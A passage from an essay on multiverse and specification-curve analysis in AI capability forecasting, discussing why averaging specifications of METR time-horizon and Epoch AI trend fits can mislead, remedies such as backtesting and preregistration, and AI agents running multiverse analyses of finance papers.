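Other sets of analyses also lean in one direction. Epoch AI compared eight curves in its study of whether progress had sped up. Five could bend only upward, and none had a ceiling. Epoch AI didn't average them, but an equal-weighted average would have favoured acceleration before anyone looked at the data. METR's auditor spent little time on each of the eleven alternative success curves and warned that some might contain mistakes. Equal weights would count a hasty alternative as much as a careful one.

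Adding more specifications doesn't solve this. All 352 specifications in the time-horizon example use METR's test results, so their errors are strongly correlated, and averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

### Options that aren't equivalent

An average can also mislead when some options are worse than others. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) point out in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that this problem grows quickly with the number of choices. If five choices have two options each, and one option is clearly better in each case, only one of the 32 specifications uses the better option every time.

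Researchers simulated data on 300 people in whom inflammation increased depression, with a true effect of 0.20. They then analyzed the data using every combination of 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, without asking whether each option made sense. The median effect across the 1,216 specifications was 0.01, so someone who relied on it would have concluded that inflammation had almost no effect.

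After the researchers kept only the options they could justify, two groups of six specifications remained. The groups differed only in whether the analyst adjusted for fatigue. The median effect was 0.15 without the adjustment and −0.02 with it. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both caused fatigue, so adjusting for it hid the real effect. A researcher who didn't know this couldn't have learned it by comparing how well the two causal models fitted the data. Averaging the two medians gives about 0.07, which is wrong under either model.

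Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend combining only options that should give practically the same answer. They recommend dropping options that are clearly worse, and reporting results separately when it's unclear which option is better. Unclear cases are probably common, because researchers' choices seldom have a strong theoretical basis, according to *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026).

For time horizons, different weights for task families are close to interchangeable because they barely change the results. METR's old penalty on steep curves is clearly worse, so it doesn't belong in the average. Choosing when the trend starts is more like the choice about fatigue. The long-run rate is better if the speedup since 2024 was a one-time gain, and the recent rate is better if the speedup will last. Averaging the two gives a rate that neither explanation predicts.

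### Why the spread is still useful

Steegen et al. accept that a list of reasonable options is subjective, but they consider it much more misleading to report a single result from one set of arbitrary choices. They designed the method mainly to show how fragile a result is, but they also suggest averaging the p-values as a possible first step. They interpret that average as the p-value of a study that picked its options at random from the list. By the same reasoning, the average date in a forecasting multiverse is the date to expect from a randomly chosen analyst, which could be far from when the milestone arrives.

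The spread of results is useful even if their average isn't. In the example with 24 specifications, the choice of where the trend starts matters about six times as much as the choice of tasks. Someone who wants a better forecast should therefore investigate why growth sped up before refining the noise correction. Simonsohn and colleagues explain that when two analysts disagree, comparing their specification curves can show whether they accept different analyses as valid or only reported different ones from nearly the same set.

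The spread has the same weakness as the average, though, because it depends on which options analysts include. Bad options make it too wide, and overlooking options makes it too narrow.

### Other remedies, and errors that everyone shares

An analyst can give more weight to the specifications that best predict data left out of the fit, instead of weighting them all equally. This works well for scoring choices, and in METR's audit it favoured one shared steepness. But an analyst can't use it to choose between curves that differ only in their future predictions.

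The best and worst of Moss's four trends were only about six points apart in how well they predicted existing AI models' results. A common formula makes each trend's weight proportional to the exponential of its score, so a six-point gap would give the best trend about 400 times the weight of the worst. When Moss included METR's older data, the gap was three points, which would make the ratio about 20. A small difference in fit to past data could therefore determine a forecast for the 2030s. Left-out tasks also come from the same suite as the rest, so they can't reveal an error that affects the whole suite.

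Another remedy is preregistration, or fixing the choices before seeing the data. This stops analysts from changing a method because the date it forecasts looks odd, which removes one source of shared bias. But Steegen et al. note that a preregistered analysis is still only one of many possible analyses, and Simonsohn et al. suggest preregistering the whole set of specifications instead.

Forecasters can also preregister their predictions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra recalls forecasting 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of anything below about 15 hours. Publishing these numbers made it easy to see that she had been too cautious, but didn't make them more accurate. If every forecaster preregisters the same overly cautious assumption, their forecasts will all err in the same direction.

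Backtesting means fitting a curve to data up to an early date and scoring its predictions of later data. Epoch AI backtested 128 combinations of four measures of progress, four ways of preparing the data and eight curves. For time horizons, it began with data up to January 2024, predicted the later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

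On three of the four measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. It reached similar conclusions with all four ways of preparing the data.

Unlike the other methods, backtesting can expose a forecasting error that all the curves share, because they will all miss the later data in the same direction. It has three weaknesses here:

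- **Hindsight.** Epoch AI chose its curves after reasoning models had appeared. An analyst in January 2024 would probably not have thought of giving them a separate trend.
- **Short tests.** Suppose the data cover three years and the true trend bends slightly upward. A straight line that is too low by a factor of 1.2 after six months will be too low by a factor of about five after four years.
- **Shared measurements.** If METR's human times are too long for the longest tasks, the later horizons contain that error too, and the predictions can look accurate anyway.

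Publishing code and data lets people with different assumptions look for a shared error, though it doesn't correct one. Nguyen and Fithian could test METR's success curve because METR's results were public. Moss had only the average human time for each task, not the individual times, so he couldn't properly account for uncertainty in the human times. Anyone who reuses published data also inherits its mistakes unless they can check the original measurements.

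### Letting AI agents run the analyses

Cost used to be a serious obstacle to analyses like these. According to Gao and Xiao, the finance experiment with 164 human teams took about 27 person-years of work. Their AI agents carried out multiverse analyses of ten published studies, producing 1,755 estimates in total. Each study took a few hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars. One agent listed the choices, and another ruled out invalid options before there were any results. A third ran the remaining specifications, and a fourth checked the work. In three of the ten studies, the agents ruled out the option the original researchers used for their main result.

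*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) then applied the approach to 324 papers, with 62,409 specifications in total. A typical paper involved 26 choices with 215 options, far too many to combine, so an agent picked four to eight choices as the most important. The median paper had 192 specifications. On average, 68% of a paper's specifications agreed with the direction of its claim, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10.

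Some of this fragility may come from the agents' difficulty in reproducing the original work. They found the original researchers' data or code for only 20 papers and usually had to rebuild the data. Even with the papers' own methods, they reproduced only 42% of the main results. For the results they reproduced, an average of 41% of specifications supported the claim, compared with 14% for the results they could not reproduce.

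Support also fell as the agents moved away from the published method. Among the results they had reproduced, the original specification supported the claim in 81% of cases when they applied their chosen statistical test. Support fell to 64% when they changed one choice and 47% when they changed three or more. The original researchers may have picked favourable options, or each change may have made the analysis a slightly worse test of the claim. Both would lower the average level of support, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

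Agents can also introduce shared errors, because copies of one AI model tend to choose the same methods. If one copy writes the menu, another copy checking it may not notice the options the first left out. Forecasters could reduce this problem by asking people with different expectations about AI to write the menu, and then using agents to run the analyses. Agents also make it easier to keep running analyses until one gives a preferred date, which is one reason Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts and the full range of results.
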